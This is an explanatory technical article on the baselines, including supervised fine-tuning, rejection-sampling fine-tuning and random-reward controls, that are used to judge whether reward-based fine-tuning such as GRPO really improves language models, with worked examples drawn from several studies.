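# Baselines for judging whether reward signals improve language model fine-tuning

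## What it means for a reward to improve fine-tuning

Fine-tuning is further training of a language model that has already learned from a large body of text. Developers use it to make the model better at a task, such as solving mathematics problems or following instructions. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), they train the model to make given example responses more probable. In reward-based fine-tuning, a person, a program or a second model scores responses, and training makes high-scoring responses more probable. Most reward-based methods come from reinforcement learning (RL). A baseline is the result that a researcher compares a method's result against. The choice of baseline matters a great deal because training with a reward usually also changes several other things about a model.

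In an invented example, a model scores 45 points out of 100 on a mathematics test. Its developers sample many responses from it, score them against known answers and train the model on the scores for a few thousand steps. It then scores 57. At least five things other than the reward could explain some or all of the 12-point gain.

There are two simple alternative explanations for the gain. The scoring selected correct worked solutions, and ordinary supervised training on those solutions might have raised the score just as much. The model also trained on mathematics for a few thousand extra steps, and almost any kind of extra training might explain part of the gain.

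A gain may also come from a change in length or format. Lyu (2026), in *Same Answer, New Box*, compared released models from before and after RL on mathematics. On 500 questions from the science test ARC-Challenge, RL raised one model's accuracy by 30.6 points when the scoring program counted only answers inside a marked box, but by 9.8 points when it also counted answers in the running text of the same outputs. The earlier model had often given the right letter outside the box. Across four pairs of models with 7 billion parameters, format accounted for 82% of the gain on multiple-choice tests outside mathematics. A larger pair from another training recipe showed almost no such effect.

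The model may also have become more consistent without learning anything new. If it already found the right answer in some attempts, training can concentrate probability on that answer, which "sharpens" the output distribution. In *Reasoning with Sampling* (2025), a sampler that favours sequences to which the base model already assigns high probability matched a leading RL method on single attempts, without training or a reward. But when Talwar, Nemeth and Moss (2026) fine-tuned models directly towards the sharpened distribution in *A Critical Look at Power Sampling when Test-Time Sharpening LLMs*, the gains were noisy and appeared only for some models and tasks.

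A score can also rise by chance. A seed is the number that fixes the random choices in a run. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) tested nine models with 20 evaluation seeds each and found standard deviations of 5 to 15 points. One of the tests it used has only 30 questions, so a 12-point gain is fewer than four questions. Training adds more randomness. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) found that the variance between training runs was roughly twice the sampling variance that error bars usually cover.

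The last candidate explanation, and the one the developers hope is true, is that the gain came from information in the scores about which responses were good.

### Policies, rewards and rollouts

A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or piece of a word). Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens in a response y gives π(y|x), the probability of the whole response given a prompt x. Reinforcement learning researchers call the distribution π the policy. A rollout is one response sampled from the model during training. The reference model, π_ref, is a frozen copy of the model from which reward-based training starts.

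Ordinary SFT minimises the negative log-likelihood (NLL), which is −log π(y|x) averaged over the example responses. This loss falls as the examples become more probable. An example with probability 0.5 contributes about 0.7, and one with probability 0.01 contributes about 4.6. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Supervised Fine-Tuning versus Reinforcement Learning*, point out that SFT is closely related to behaviour cloning, the RL term for imitating demonstrations without a reward.

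A reward r(x,y) is a number assigned to a response y to a prompt x. It can come from a reward model, which is a network trained to score responses, usually on human preferences, or from a verifier, which is a program that checks a response, for example against a known answer. The advantage is the reward minus the reward expected for that prompt. If a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong answer earns 0, a correct answer has an advantage of 0.1 on a problem the model solves nine times in ten, and 0.9 on a problem it solves once in ten.

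Many methods also limit how far the model may drift. They measure drift with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average of log π(y|x) − log π_ref(y|x) over the policy's own responses. It is zero when the two models agree. The usual objective is then:

expected reward − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref)

A larger β keeps the policy closer to the reference model. The ideal solution multiplies each reference probability by exp(r/β) and rescales the results to sum to 1, as Talwar and colleagues set out.

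Offline methods learn from a fixed set of responses, while on-policy methods learn from responses the current model has just sampled. *Large Language Model Post-Training* (2026), a survey, divides methods mainly by this difference. When the data come from a different model, some methods correct for the mismatch with an importance weight, which is the ratio of a response's probability under the current model to its probability under the model that produced the data.

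### One update, different weights

Despite their different names, most of these methods change the model's parameters in proportion to the average, over the training responses, of

w(x,y) ∇ log π(y|x)

The gradient ∇ log π(y|x) is the direction in parameter space that makes y more probable. The weight w scales the update, and a negative weight makes y less probable. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) put SFT and several reward-based methods into this form, and *Towards a Unified View of Large Language Model Post-Training* (Lv, Zuo and colleagues, 2025) did the same for more algorithms. The methods differ in where the response comes from and how they set the weight.

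| Method | Who wrote y | Weight w(x,y) | Can w be negative? |
|---|---|---|---|
| NLL training (SFT) | People or another model | 1 | No |
| Rejection-sampling fine-tuning (RFT) | Usually the starting model | 1 if the reward accepts y, otherwise 0 | No |
| Weighted behaviour cloning (wBC) | People or any model, in a fixed dataset | The reward | Only if the reward can be |
| Advantage weighting | People or any model, in a fixed dataset | The advantage, often times an importance weight | Yes, unless the method discards those cases |
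| Unlikelihood training | People or any model; y is a known bad output | −p/(1−p), for a bad token of probability p | Always |
| REINFORCE | The current model | The reward, often minus an expected reward | Yes |
| GRPO | The current model, in groups | The group advantage | Yes |

Baheti, Lu and colleagues (2023) show in *Leftover Lunch* that the offline methods are closely related. Their reward-weighted objective becomes NLL training when the reward and the importance weight both equal 1, and wBC when only the importance weight does. If the reward is always 0 or 1, wBC is the same as RFT on the same responses. Direct preference optimization (DPO) also weights responses, but it trains on pairs, with a positive weight on the preferred response and a negative weight on the rejected one.

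GRPO, or group relative policy optimization, samples a group of G responses to each prompt and uses the group as its own yardstick:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r₁, …, r_G)) / std(r₁, …, r_G)

Suppose three of eight responses are correct and get a reward of 1, and the other five get 0. The mean is 0.375 and the standard deviation is 0.48, so each correct response gets a weight of about +1.29 and each wrong one about −0.77. If only one of the eight is correct, its weight rises to about +2.65. If all eight are correct or all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that prompt. RFT would give each of the three correct responses in the first group a weight of 1 and the other five a weight of 0.

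Proximal policy optimization (PPO) is an older algorithm that estimates the expected reward with a learned value function. It also clips the importance weight to a narrow band around 1, so a token's gradient becomes zero once the update has moved the token's probability far enough in the direction given by the sign of its advantage.

The column on who wrote y matters as much as the weights. Training with a weight of 1 on every response is ordinary imitation when someone else wrote the responses, but it doesn't change the model on average when the current model sampled them, because the pushes towards different responses cancel. Jiang and colleagues make a related point by rewriting NLL training as if the model had sampled its own responses. The implied reward is then 1/π(y|x) for reproducing the demonstration exactly and 0 for everything else, so the least probable demonstrations get the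 largest reward.

*DeepSeekMath* includes an attempt to separate the two columns, using a 1.3-billion-parameter model. RFT on fresh samples from the current model clearly beat RFT on samples from the starting model, with only the source of the responses changed. GRPO then beat RFT on fresh samples, but this result is harder to interpret because GRPO both added negative weights and replaced the rule-based check with a reward model.

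### Three claims and the comparison each one needs

"The reward improved the model" can mean that the trained model beats the starting model, that the reward-based method beats a simpler objective, or that the information in the reward caused the gain. These claims need different comparisons, and Chaudhry (2026) ran all of them in one experiment in *Is it RL or Data?*. Chaudhry trained Qwen3-4B-Base, a 4-billion-parameter model, on 100 counting problems of mixed difficulty, each with one integer answer that a verifier could check.

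| Claim | Comparison | Accuracy in Chaudhry's experiment |
|---|---|---|
| The trained model beats the starting model | GRPO against no further training | 78.8% against 67.3% |
| The method beats a simpler objective | GRPO against RFT, with the same prompts, verifier and number of rollouts | 78.8% against 69.6% |
| The reward's information causes the gain | GRPO with the real reward against GRPO with a control reward | 78.7% against 63.7% (format only) and 47.7% (random) |

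A control reward replaces the real reward with one that carries less information about quality, or none. Chaudhry's random reward was a coin toss, and the format reward gave credit to any complete response that stated a final answer, right or wrong. All three claims hold in this experiment, but it covers one synthetic task and one model, with three training seeds for the main arms and one for each control.

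Some of these claims can easily be true while others are false. Suppose the model that rose from 45 to 57 also reaches 57 with RFT using the same verifier, but only 46 with RFT on randomly chosen responses. The reward's information then accounts for 11 points of the gain, and the RL algorithm adds nothing to what selection achieves. Because RFT also uses the reward, though with a simpler objective, losing to RFT is evidence against the algorithm but provides little evidence about the reward.

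The opposite failure also occurs, where a model improves even though its reward carries no information about correctness. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on faulty verifiers, describes training in which random rewards raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. Most of the gain therefore did not depend on the rewards being correct. Llama and OLMo2 models improved little under random rewards, or got worse.

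In *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026) tested a reward model built by their own company, changing only the reward in their GRPO recipe. Accuracy on the mathematics test MATH500 rose from 72.2% to 76.8% with their reward and to 76.9% with a reward based on the answer key, while a random reward added only 0.65 points. These results are good evidence that the reward's information mattered. But without an SFT or RFT arm, we can't tell whether a simpler objective would have done as well with the same scores.

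Random rewards lowered the score by 19.6 points in Chaudhry's experiment, barely changed it in Agnihotri and Kapoor's, and raised it by 21.4 points for Qwen2.5-Math-7B. A researcher therefore cannot reuse a control from someone else's paper. Even using the same data may not be enough. In *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026), two checkpoints of one OLMo-2 model learned differently from identical rollouts and random rewards. Subtracting the random-reward score from the real-reward score can also overstate the improvement. In Chaudhry's experiment, the real reward beat the random one by 31 points, but GRPO with the real reward improved on the starting model by only about 11, because the random reward had lowered the score. It makes sense to report the starting model's score beside every control.

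Claims about simpler objectives have a different weak point, the quality of the simpler arm. Limozin, Durech and colleagues (2026), in *SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning*, found two bugs in widely used training software that had weakened the SFT baselines in a series of papers. Fixing both raised an SFT model's average score from 48.3 to 54.0. On mathematics, SFT followed by ordinary RL then outscored every method they compared that mixes SFT and RL, including the one Lv and colleagues had proposed. The marginal value of a reward-based step is its gain over the best arm without it, and a broken baseline makes that gain look larger than it is.

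### The order of work

Researchers should state the claim and choose the measure before any training. Chaudhry wrote down the hypotheses and the success criterion six days before the first run. The choice of measure can reverse a result, so someone who picks it afterwards can report either a gain or a loss. For example, the format-only reward lowered accuracy from 67.3% to 63.7% when the model always chose its most probable next token, but raised it from 42.5% to 60.3% when the model sampled at random.

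The simpler objectives are tested next, since they often take little compute and may answer the question. If NLL training on good examples already raises the hypothetical model's score to 57, the reward-based step adds nothing on that measure. The control rewards are tested after that, with the same starting model and every other setting unchanged.

The researcher then matches budgets and reruns any arm that had a smaller one. The researcher also needs to specify what "the same budget" means, because arms can match on one measure and differ on others. Chaudhry gave GRPO and RFT 19,200 rollouts each on the mixed prompts, but RFT took 1,992 optimiser steps and GRPO took 300. Chaudhry also tried nine configurations for each RFT arm and only one for GRPO.

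The difference is worth estimating only then, with several training seeds per arm and the same test questions for all of them. Agnihotri and Kapoor tested one unchanged checkpoint twice and got 74.85% and 73.90%, a gap of almost one percentage point. If the hypothetical model scores 57 and the best simpler arm scores 54, one run of each is probably not enough to tell them apart.

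## First baseline: supervised training on good examples

The simplest baseline for a reward-based method is supervised training on good responses, with the negative log-likelihood (NLL) loss and no reward model. To make the comparison fair, the researcher has to choose carefully which responses to train on, how long to train and at what learning rate, and what to do when the starting model has already had supervised training.

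### Which responses count as good

A preference dataset usually holds two responses to each prompt, one that a person preferred and one they rejected. The supervised baseline, trained with negative log-likelihood (NLL), can use all the responses or only the preferred ones. Training on all of them measures the effect of exposure to this kind of text alone. Training only on the preferred ones also uses the preference labels, so if both versions train for the same number of steps, the difference in their results estimates how much the labels help.

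*Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), the paper that introduced DPO, includes a baseline called Preferred-FT, which is trained only on preferred responses. Baheti and colleagues used a dataset of 143,000 training conversations about helpful and harmless assistance. They also trained their NLL baseline only on the preferred responses, while they trained DPO on both the preferred and rejected ones.

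This arm needs no reward model, but people must choose which responses to keep. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) treats supervised training on selected responses as a form of reward-weighted training. Dropping a rejected response is the same as giving it a reward of 0. If a reward-based method beats this arm, it made better use of the preferences than selection alone. To measure what the preferences themselves contributed, the researcher also needs the arm trained on all responses.

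A similar step can go unnoticed in mathematics demonstrations. Limozin and colleagues trained their SFT arm on solutions to about 46,000 problems, from a dataset in which a verifier had already filtered out wrong solutions. The SFT data therefore carried some information about correctness before any RL began.

A preferred response may also be better than its alternative without being good. In *Olmo 3* (2025), a report on a family of open models, the preferred responses came from a model with 32 billion parameters and the rejected ones from a much weaker model with 0.6 billion. Further supervised training on the preferred responses lowered the SFT model's score on every evaluation, while DPO on the same pairs produced strong gains in mathematics and code. The Olmo team suspects that the preferred responses were weaker than examples the model had already learned from. Beating the NLL arm means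 little in such a case, so the reward-based method should have to beat the unchanged SFT model, which scores higher.

### Epochs, learning rate and software

An epoch is one pass through the training examples, and the learning rate sets the size of each update. A sound procedure is to try several learning rates, save the model after every epoch, score each saved model on a validation set that shares no questions with the test, and run the test only on the model with the highest validation score.

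Choosing the epoch by validation loss, which is the NLL on examples outside the training set, takes less compute. The ablations in *Select and Improve* (2026) use the epoch with the lowest validation loss out of 20, because sampling enough responses for a full evaluation took much more compute than the training itself. But the epoch with the lowest loss may not have the highest accuracy. In *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training*, Kang, Kuchnik and colleagues (2025) trained models repeatedly on the same mathematics examples and found that accuracy kept improving while the validation loss rose. The NLL arm is meant to show the best accuracy available without a reward, so it makes sense to choose its epoch by validation accuracy where the compute budget allows.

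Copying a learning rate from another paper is risky. Limozin and colleagues reproduced an SFT baseline that used a rate of 5×10⁻⁶ and got an average score of 48.3. With ten times that rate, half the batch size and a different schedule, the same model reached 53.8. These changes alone cut the lead of the original paper's proposed method from 7.6 points to 2.1.

The error can also go the other way. *Features as Rewards* (2026) trains a model to correct and retract its own false statements. SFT at a learning rate of 3×10⁻⁵ often produced gibberish, while 6×10⁻⁶ was stable. The stable SFT model improved on the starting model by 8 percentage points in one setting but finished more than 15 points behind the RL model. The researchers tried only those two learning rates and evaluated the SFT model on one seed, so better tuning might have narrowed the gap.

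Software faults can weaken the baseline just as much. Training programs often split a batch into smaller pieces to save memory and add up the gradients before each update. One of the two bugs that Limozin and colleagues found discarded the gradients from every piece except the first. The other gave each piece equal weight regardless of its length. Suppose one piece has 100 tokens with an average loss of 2.0 and another has 900 tokens with an average loss of 1.0. The correct average is 1.1, but the faulty program computes 1.5 because it gives the short piece half the weight instead of a tenth.

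Neither bug stopped training or produced an error message. The gradient bug lowered only the baselines' scores, because the mixed SFT and RL methods ran in different software that did not have it. Limozin and colleagues confirmed their repairs by training the same arm in an independent program, which gave a score of 53.8, compared with 54.0 for the repaired one. Such a check is worth doing when a paper's main claim depends on beating SFT.

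### When the starting model has already had NLL training

Reward-based training often starts from a model that has already had SFT. Comparing the final model with that starting model mixes the effect of the reward with the effect of more training. The control is a continued-NLL arm, which starts from the same saved model and trains for the same number of further steps on the same prompts, but with the NLL loss. Its learning rate needs to be retuned because many SFT schedules end with a rate close to zero.

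Baheti and colleagues ran this control on an assistant model already trained with NLL on the dataset. Every method continued from that model for roughly the same number of steps. Further NLL training raised the average reward from 44.7 to 51.9, more than halfway to the 57.3 their own method reached. On a second task, replying to Reddit comments, the starting model had already been through six epochs of NLL training, and three more raised its reward only from 2.93 to 2.95 out of 5. Extra steps can therefore raise reward a lot or hardly at all, and the only way to find out is to run the control.

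The reward-based stage often adds new prompts as well as more training steps. *Agent-R²* (2026) controls for the new prompts in an experiment on agents for office work. A 4-billion-parameter model scored 45.3 after SFT on about 3,000 examples and 51.0 after RL on about 1,000 additional tasks. An SFT model trained on expert solutions to all 4,000 tasks scored 45.5, so more demonstrations explain very little of the 5.7-point gain. The control matches the tasks but not the compute, since RL also has to sample responses.

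*Grounding Computer Use Agents on Human Demonstrations* (2025) suggests that RL may help more when its training data is new to the model. The paper trains models to find the right place to click on a screen. RL on 10,000 examples from one dataset helped least when SFT had already used that dataset. In the main experiment, where SFT had used it, RL raised the average score from 66.4 to 68.4 for a 3-billion-parameter model and from 69.2 to 70.5 for a 7-billion-parameter model.

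### What GRPO added after SFT in a controlled experiment

Researchers usually report the gain of a whole training pipeline, or the gain of RL over a base model. *Measuring the Marginal Value of Verifier-Based RL Beyond Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Sagtani and Garg, 2026) instead reports the gain of RL over the SFT model it started from, with an interval for the difference.

The benchmark has 1,877 synthetic tasks about failed training runs on graphics processors. Each task presents a broken configuration, performance summaries and log extracts. The model has to name the fault, compute quantities such as the true batch size, and correct the settings. A program checks each part and gives partial credit, so scores run from 0 to 1. There are 1,200 training tasks, 200 hard tasks, 236 test tasks and 241 out-of-distribution (OOD) tasks, which use wording and variants that do not occur in training. An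 early version leaked its answers, and a simple keyword rule scored 1.000 on it. The same rule scored 0.296 on the repaired version.

Sagtani and Garg first asked whether a model learns these tasks better from demonstrations or from a reward. In a pilot, they trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a 3-billion-parameter model, with either one epoch of SFT on correct answers or 15 steps of GRPO. On the hard tasks, SFT raised the mean reward from 0.311 to 0.785, while GRPO raised it to 0.314. Because the model nearly solved the benchmark after SFT, they changed the question to what GRPO adds after SFT and recorded the change in writing before the full run.

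The full run had four arms: the unchanged model, two epochs of SFT, the same SFT followed by 60 steps of GRPO, and 60 steps of GRPO alone. The GRPO-only arm was included to check whether the pilot had stopped too early. GRPO would start from the SFT model only if that model scored at least 0.70 on the hard tasks, which prevented a broken SFT run from serving as the baseline. The mean rewards were as follows.

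| Tasks | Unchanged model | SFT | SFT then GRPO | GRPO alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard (200) | 0.309 | 0.828 | 0.830 | 0.325 |
| OOD (241) | 0.340 | 0.855 | 0.858 | 0.370 |
| Test (236) | 0.338 | 0.856 | 0.857 | 0.361 |

The GRPO-only arm finished with a mean reward about 0.5 below SFT's, and quadrupling the number of GRPO steps did not close the gap. Sagtani and Garg treated results on the test tasks as descriptive only, because they had already looked at those tasks in the pilot.

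The main statistical tests, fixed in advance, pooled tasks that require a computed quantity with tasks where correcting one fault changes the right value for another. For each task, the SFT model's score was subtracted from the score after GRPO. The tasks were then resampled 10,000 times to get a 95% interval for the average difference. On 180 hard tasks, GRPO added an average of 0.22 points (95% interval −0.06 to +0.51), which counts as "no detectable gain" under wording also agreed in advance. On 168 out-of-distribution tasks, it added 0.33 points (+0.02 to +0.68), which counts as "modest but measurable".

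The evidence for the OOD gain is weak. The gain was one of two main results tested, and its interval only just excludes zero and covers variation between tasks but not between training runs. The experiment also had no arm that continued NLL training. The SFT model scored 0.785 on the hard tasks after one epoch in the pilot and 0.828 after two epochs in the full run, a rise of 4.3 points. Another epoch could plausibly have added more than the third of a point that GRPO added.

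### Headroom and identical errors

A small gain from GRPO might mean that SFT had left little to improve. Sagtani and Garg checked this by calculating the headroom, which is the average over tasks of 1 minus the score. On the hard tasks, the unchanged model scored 0.309, which leaves 69.1 points of headroom. SFT gained 51.9 of those points, or 75%, and left 17.2. GRPO gained 0.22 points, about 1.3% of that remainder. On the OOD tasks, SFT gained 51.5 of 66.0 points, or 78%, and GRPO gained 0.33 points, about 2.3% of the remaining 14.5. The GRPO percentages are approximate because the GRPO gains come from the pooled tasks, while the headroom covers all tasks.

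So there was room for improvement, but GRPO improved the results very little. A comparison with the unchanged model would have been very misleading, because SFT followed by GRPO beat that model by 51.8 points on the OOD tasks, and SFT alone accounts for 51.5 of those points.

Sagtani and Garg think the explanation is the kind of errors that remained after SFT. When they sampled three responses to each task, all three got the same score on 95 of the 160 hard tasks that the SFT model had not fully solved, and on 89 of 163 OOD tasks. The model seems to have missed the same part of the task each time. If eight responses each miss the same one of three parts and score 0.67, GRPO gets no training signal from them, just as it gets none from a group that is entirely right or entirely wrong.

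Sagtani and Garg present this as a hypothesis, and the evidence for it is indirect. They counted identical scores among three responses during testing, but GRPO trained on groups of eight with more random sampling. Suppose each response has a 10% chance of departing from the usual score. Three responses would all get the usual score about 73% of the time, but eight would only about 43% of the time. Training groups therefore probably varied more than the test figures suggest. With partial credit, two different errors can also earn the same score. Counting the groups with zero advantage during training would be a more direct check. If the hypothesis is right, RL should also add more when a model's errors vary from sample to sample. Sagtani and Garg leave that question to future work.

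The experiment also used only one 3-billion-parameter model, one training seed and 60 GRPO steps at a low learning rate. With 16 prompts per step, GRPO used at most 960 prompts, while SFT went through all 1,200 training tasks twice. The demonstrations were also perfect, because the program that generated the tasks supplied the answers. Demonstrations with mistakes would probably leave RL more room to improve the model.

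Limozin and colleagues found much larger gains from RL after SFT. 500 steps of GRPO raised the average mathematics score of Qwen2.5-Math-7B from 52.2 to 57.0, and a similar run raised Llama-3.1-8B from 33.9 to 43.7, with three seeds per arm. The number of steps probably doesn't fully explain the difference from Sagtani and Garg's result, since the Qwen model reached 55.6 after only 50 steps at five times their learning rate. The models, tasks and demonstrations also differed, so the two results don't give a general figure for what RL adds. Limozin and colleagues' main comparison has no continued-NLL arm either, so it doesn't show how much of the gain came from further training.

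### SFT as a rival and SFT as a starting point

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) has two roles in these experiments. It provides a baseline that shows how well a model can do without the reward-based step, and it prepares the model for that step. The SFT model that scores best on its own may not lead to the best score after RL, so a researcher should choose the baseline by its own score and the starting point by its score after RL.

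Kang and colleagues trained hundreds of models with up to 12 billion parameters, first with SFT and then with GRPO. They averaged accuracy over seven mathematics benchmarks. For Llama3-8B-Instruct, the score after SFT explained only 43% of the variation in the score after RL.

Repeating examples was one cause of the mismatch. A Mistral model kept improving for up to four epochs of SFT, but its post-RL score levelled off after two. Training on the shortest solutions raised the SFT score faster than training on randomly chosen ones, but led to a lower score after RL. Some SFT runs greatly improved Qwen3-4B-Base, yet the model performed worse after RL than when RL started from the base model. Less SFT was not always better, though. In most of the experiments, two epochs on half of the examples beat one epoch on all of them, both before and after RL.

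Pass@64 predicted the final score better than ordinary accuracy did. Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k sampled responses is correct. If c of n responses are correct, Kang and colleagues estimate it as

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k responses from n. A model that solves a problem in 2 of 256 attempts has a pass@1 of 0.8% but a pass@64 of 44%. This matters for GRPO, which needs at least one correct response in a group to learn from a problem marked only right or wrong.

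Kang and colleagues compared different SFT datasets and found that pass@64 predicted scores after RL better than pass@1 did. The rank correlation between predicted and actual scores rose from 0.69 with pass@1 to 0.94 with pass@64 for the Llama model, and from 0.70 to 0.98 for the Mistral model. Validation loss also worked well for choosing the number of examples and epochs within one dataset, but it can't be used to rank different datasets, because part of the loss then reflects how much each dataset differs from the validation examples. All of this evidence comes from mathematics tasks, with GRPO as the RL method. Each recipe's final score is also the best of at least four RL runs, so it may be higher than a typical run would give.

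Studies of other tasks found similar results. In *GUI Exploration Lab* (2025), which trains agents to navigate screens, the model given one epoch of SFT began RL with lower rewards than models given more epochs, but finished with the highest. *Scaling Generalist Data-Analytic Agents* (2025) found that RL improved models less when more epochs of SFT came before it. Longer RL can also make the starting model matter less. In *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1* (2025), large gaps between some SFT models on a mathematics competition became much smaller as RL continued.

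The choice of SFT model can change the apparent value of RL. Suppose a model scores 50 after one epoch of SFT, and RL from that point raises the score to 58. After four epochs of SFT the model scores 54, and RL raises that only to 56. A researcher who uses the one-epoch model as both the starting point for RL and the baseline reports a gain of 8 points, while one who uses the four-epoch model for both reports 2. Comparing the best model with RL to the best model without it gives a gain of 4 points (58 minus 54).

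Sagtani and Garg used their two-epoch model both as the baseline and as the starting point for GRPO. It was a strong baseline, but a one-epoch model might have made more varied errors and given GRPO more to learn from. Their experiment doesn't rule out that GRPO would have reached a higher final score if it had started from the one-epoch model.

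## Second baseline: using the reward only to select examples

Supervised training on good examples measures how well a model does without a reward. A stricter baseline uses the same reward as the RL method, but only to choose which of the model's own responses to train on. If RL still does better with the same prompts and budget, the gain comes from how it collects samples and uses their scores.

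### Best-of-n sampling

Best-of-n sampling needs no training. The model writes n responses to a prompt, a reward model or verifier scores them, and the user gets the one with the highest score. With a perfect verifier, a model that solves a problem with probability p on each attempt succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, which equals pass@n. If p is 0.2, eight attempts raise the chance of success from 20% to 83%.

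Best-of-n is therefore a test of the reward that takes little compute. If the highest-scoring of 25 responses is no better than a randomly chosen one, the reward doesn't distinguish good responses from bad ones among those the model generates, and training on the responses it selects probably won't help much.

Compared with a trained model, best-of-n takes n times as much compute per prompt and needs the reward at inference time. It is a practical alternative to RL when the reward comes from a reward model, which can score responses to new prompts. A verifier that relies on an answer key can't score responses to problems without known answers, so best-of-n with such a verifier only shows what perfect selection would achieve.

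### RFT in one round and in many

Rejection-sampling fine-tuning (RFT) trains the model on the selected responses, so that the user later needs only one attempt. One round has four steps:

1. Sample several responses to each training prompt from the starting model.
2. Score every response.
3. Keep the responses that the verifier accepts, or the highest-scoring ones if the score comes from a reward model.
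4. Train the starting model on the kept responses with the ordinary NLL loss.

Prompts that the model already solves dominate the resulting data. Out of 192 responses per prompt, RFT keeps about 173 for a prompt with a 90% success rate and about 19 for one with a 10% success rate. The easier prompt's correct responses therefore get nine times as much total weight as the harder prompt's. In GRPO, the two totals are equal on average, because if a fraction q of the G responses in a group is correct, the advantages of the correct responses add up to G√(q(1 − q)), which is the same for q = 0.1 and q = 0.9.

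A single draw of responses also goes out of date. If training raises the success rate on a prompt from 2% to 20%, a new draw of 192 would contain about 38 correct responses instead of 4. Iterated RFT therefore samples again from the improved model. *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning* (Xiong, Yao and colleagues, 2025) and *RL in Name Only?* (Samineni, Kalwar and colleagues, 2025) describe several versions, which differ in how they sample and which model they train.

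| Method | Samples | Model trained in each round | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-round RFT | Several per prompt, from the starting model | The starting model | NLL on accepted responses |
| STaR | The single most probable response, from the latest model | The original model | NLL on accepted responses |
| RAFT | Several per prompt, from the latest model | The latest model | NLL on the highest-scoring responses |
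| ReST | Several per prompt, from the latest model | The latest model | Weighted by reward |
| ReST-EM | Several per prompt, from the latest model | The original model | NLL on accepted responses |

RFT can use anywhere from one round to thousands. With the most rounds, the model samples again before every update, and RFT is itself a simple RL algorithm. *Optimizing Chain-of-Thought Reasoners via Gradient Variance Minimization in Rejection Sampling and RL* (2025) makes this point about RAFT, which it treats as a variant of REINFORCE with a reward of 1 or 0. Two researchers who both report comparing RL with RFT may therefore have tested quite different things.

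### A comparison with one draw of samples

Chaudhry compared GRPO with RFT on the counting problems described earlier. In each problem, the model must filter and transform a range of integers (for example, by keeping the even numbers and squaring them), then compute a quantity such as the median. The starting model answered each problem eight times. Problems with at least six correct answers counted as easy, those with two to five as medium, and those with none or one as hard.

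The experiment compared the two methods on three sets of training prompts: 100 easy problems, 100 of mixed difficulty, and a curated set of 73. The curated set contained the mixed problems that the starting model had solved between one and seven times out of eight. GRPO gets no signal from a group of answers that are all right or all wrong, so it in effect filters its own training data. The curated set tested whether this filtering was GRPO's main advantage. If it were, RFT should recover most of that advantage when trained on these already filtered prompts. Chaudhry predicted this result in advance.

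Each method had 19,200 rollouts on the easy and mixed sets. RFT drew them all at the start, 192 for each prompt, while GRPO drew eight responses to each of eight prompts at every step. On the curated set, RFT had only 14,016 responses, from 73 prompts, while GRPO kept its full budget. The hyperparameter search mentioned earlier covered only RFT and varied the learning rate and number of epochs over 27 runs across the three sets. On the mixed set, validation scores ranged from 57% to 67%. Some of that spread is noise, because the validation set had only 100 problems, but a poor choice of settings could clearly have weakened the baseline.

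A training fault could have weakened this baseline too. In the first RFT runs, the loss left out the token that ends a response, and 36% of validation responses reached the length limit. Chaudhry corrected the loss and restarted the sweep.

A difference counted only if it exceeded twice the pooled standard deviation between seeds on 300 test problems and had the same sign on 200 harder out-of-distribution (OOD) problems. This criterion was fixed in advance. With three seeds per arm, the test results were as follows.

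| Training prompts | RFT | GRPO | GRPO's lead in points (95% interval) | Lead needed to count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 65.9% | 74.3% | 8.4 (4.8 to 12.1) | 5.8 |
| Mixed | 69.6% | 78.8% | 9.2 (4.8 to 13.7) | 1.6 |
| Curated | 66.9% | 77.8% | 10.9 (6.7 to 15.1) | 2.8 |

All three differences met the criterion. Chaudhry preregistered only the curated comparison and added the other two after seeing the test results. Those two are still useful because they match the number of rollouts, so they rule out the extra rollouts as the main reason for GRPO's lead on the curated set.

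The starting model scored 67.3%, so RFT barely improved on it, and GRPO's lead over RFT is about as large as its gain from training. Most of that gain came from hard problems. The starting model solved 29.0% of them and the RFT models between 23.3% and 29.7%, while the GRPO models solved 40.7%, 58.0% and 52.7% after training on the easy, mixed and curated sets. The RFT data probably contributed to this gap, because hard problems made up 34 of the 100 mixed prompts but only 595 of the 7,961 responses that RFT kept. Chaudhry did not test limiting the number of responses per prompt, which would be a simple way to strengthen the baseline.

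RFT scored 2.7 points lower when trained on the curated set than on the mixed one. The filter may have been too coarse. It dropped 20 hard prompts because eight attempts had produced no correct response, yet the larger draw of 192 contained at least one correct response for 95 of the 100 mixed prompts. At least 15 of the dropped prompts therefore had a correct response to train on. Curation made almost no difference for GRPO, as expected given its own filter. During training on the mixed set, the share of groups without any signal rose from 26–29% early on to 61–70% at the end.

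### Iteration, controls and truncated answers

Chaudhry also tested an iterated version of RFT on the curated prompts, with three rounds of 64 responses per prompt. It scored 70.1%, 3.2 points above one-round RFT and 7.7 below GRPO. Iteration closed about 30% of the 10.9-point gap between one-round RFT and GRPO.

That share is uncertain. Fresher samples may not explain all 3.2 points, because the iterated arm also took more optimiser steps than the one-round arm and trained on more responses. Evaluating the same model on a different machine could also change its score by up to 2.3 points. However, fresher samples could explain more than the 3.2 points, because the iterated arm had no hyperparameter search of its own and GRPO sampled from an updated model 300 times rather than three.

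The control rewards test whether GRPO's gain depended on the verifier being right. It did on the counting problems, where the format-only and random rewards left the model at 63.7% and 47.7%, below its starting score. On GSM8K, however, a set of school mathematics problems not used in training, the starting model scored 88.0%, the three GRPO arms between 92.7% and 93.3%, and the format-only control 93.2%. The improvement on GSM8K could therefore be due entirely to format.

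Chaudhry ran these controls only with GRPO. An RFT arm trained on randomly chosen responses would have shown whether using the verifier to select responses raised the RFT scores.

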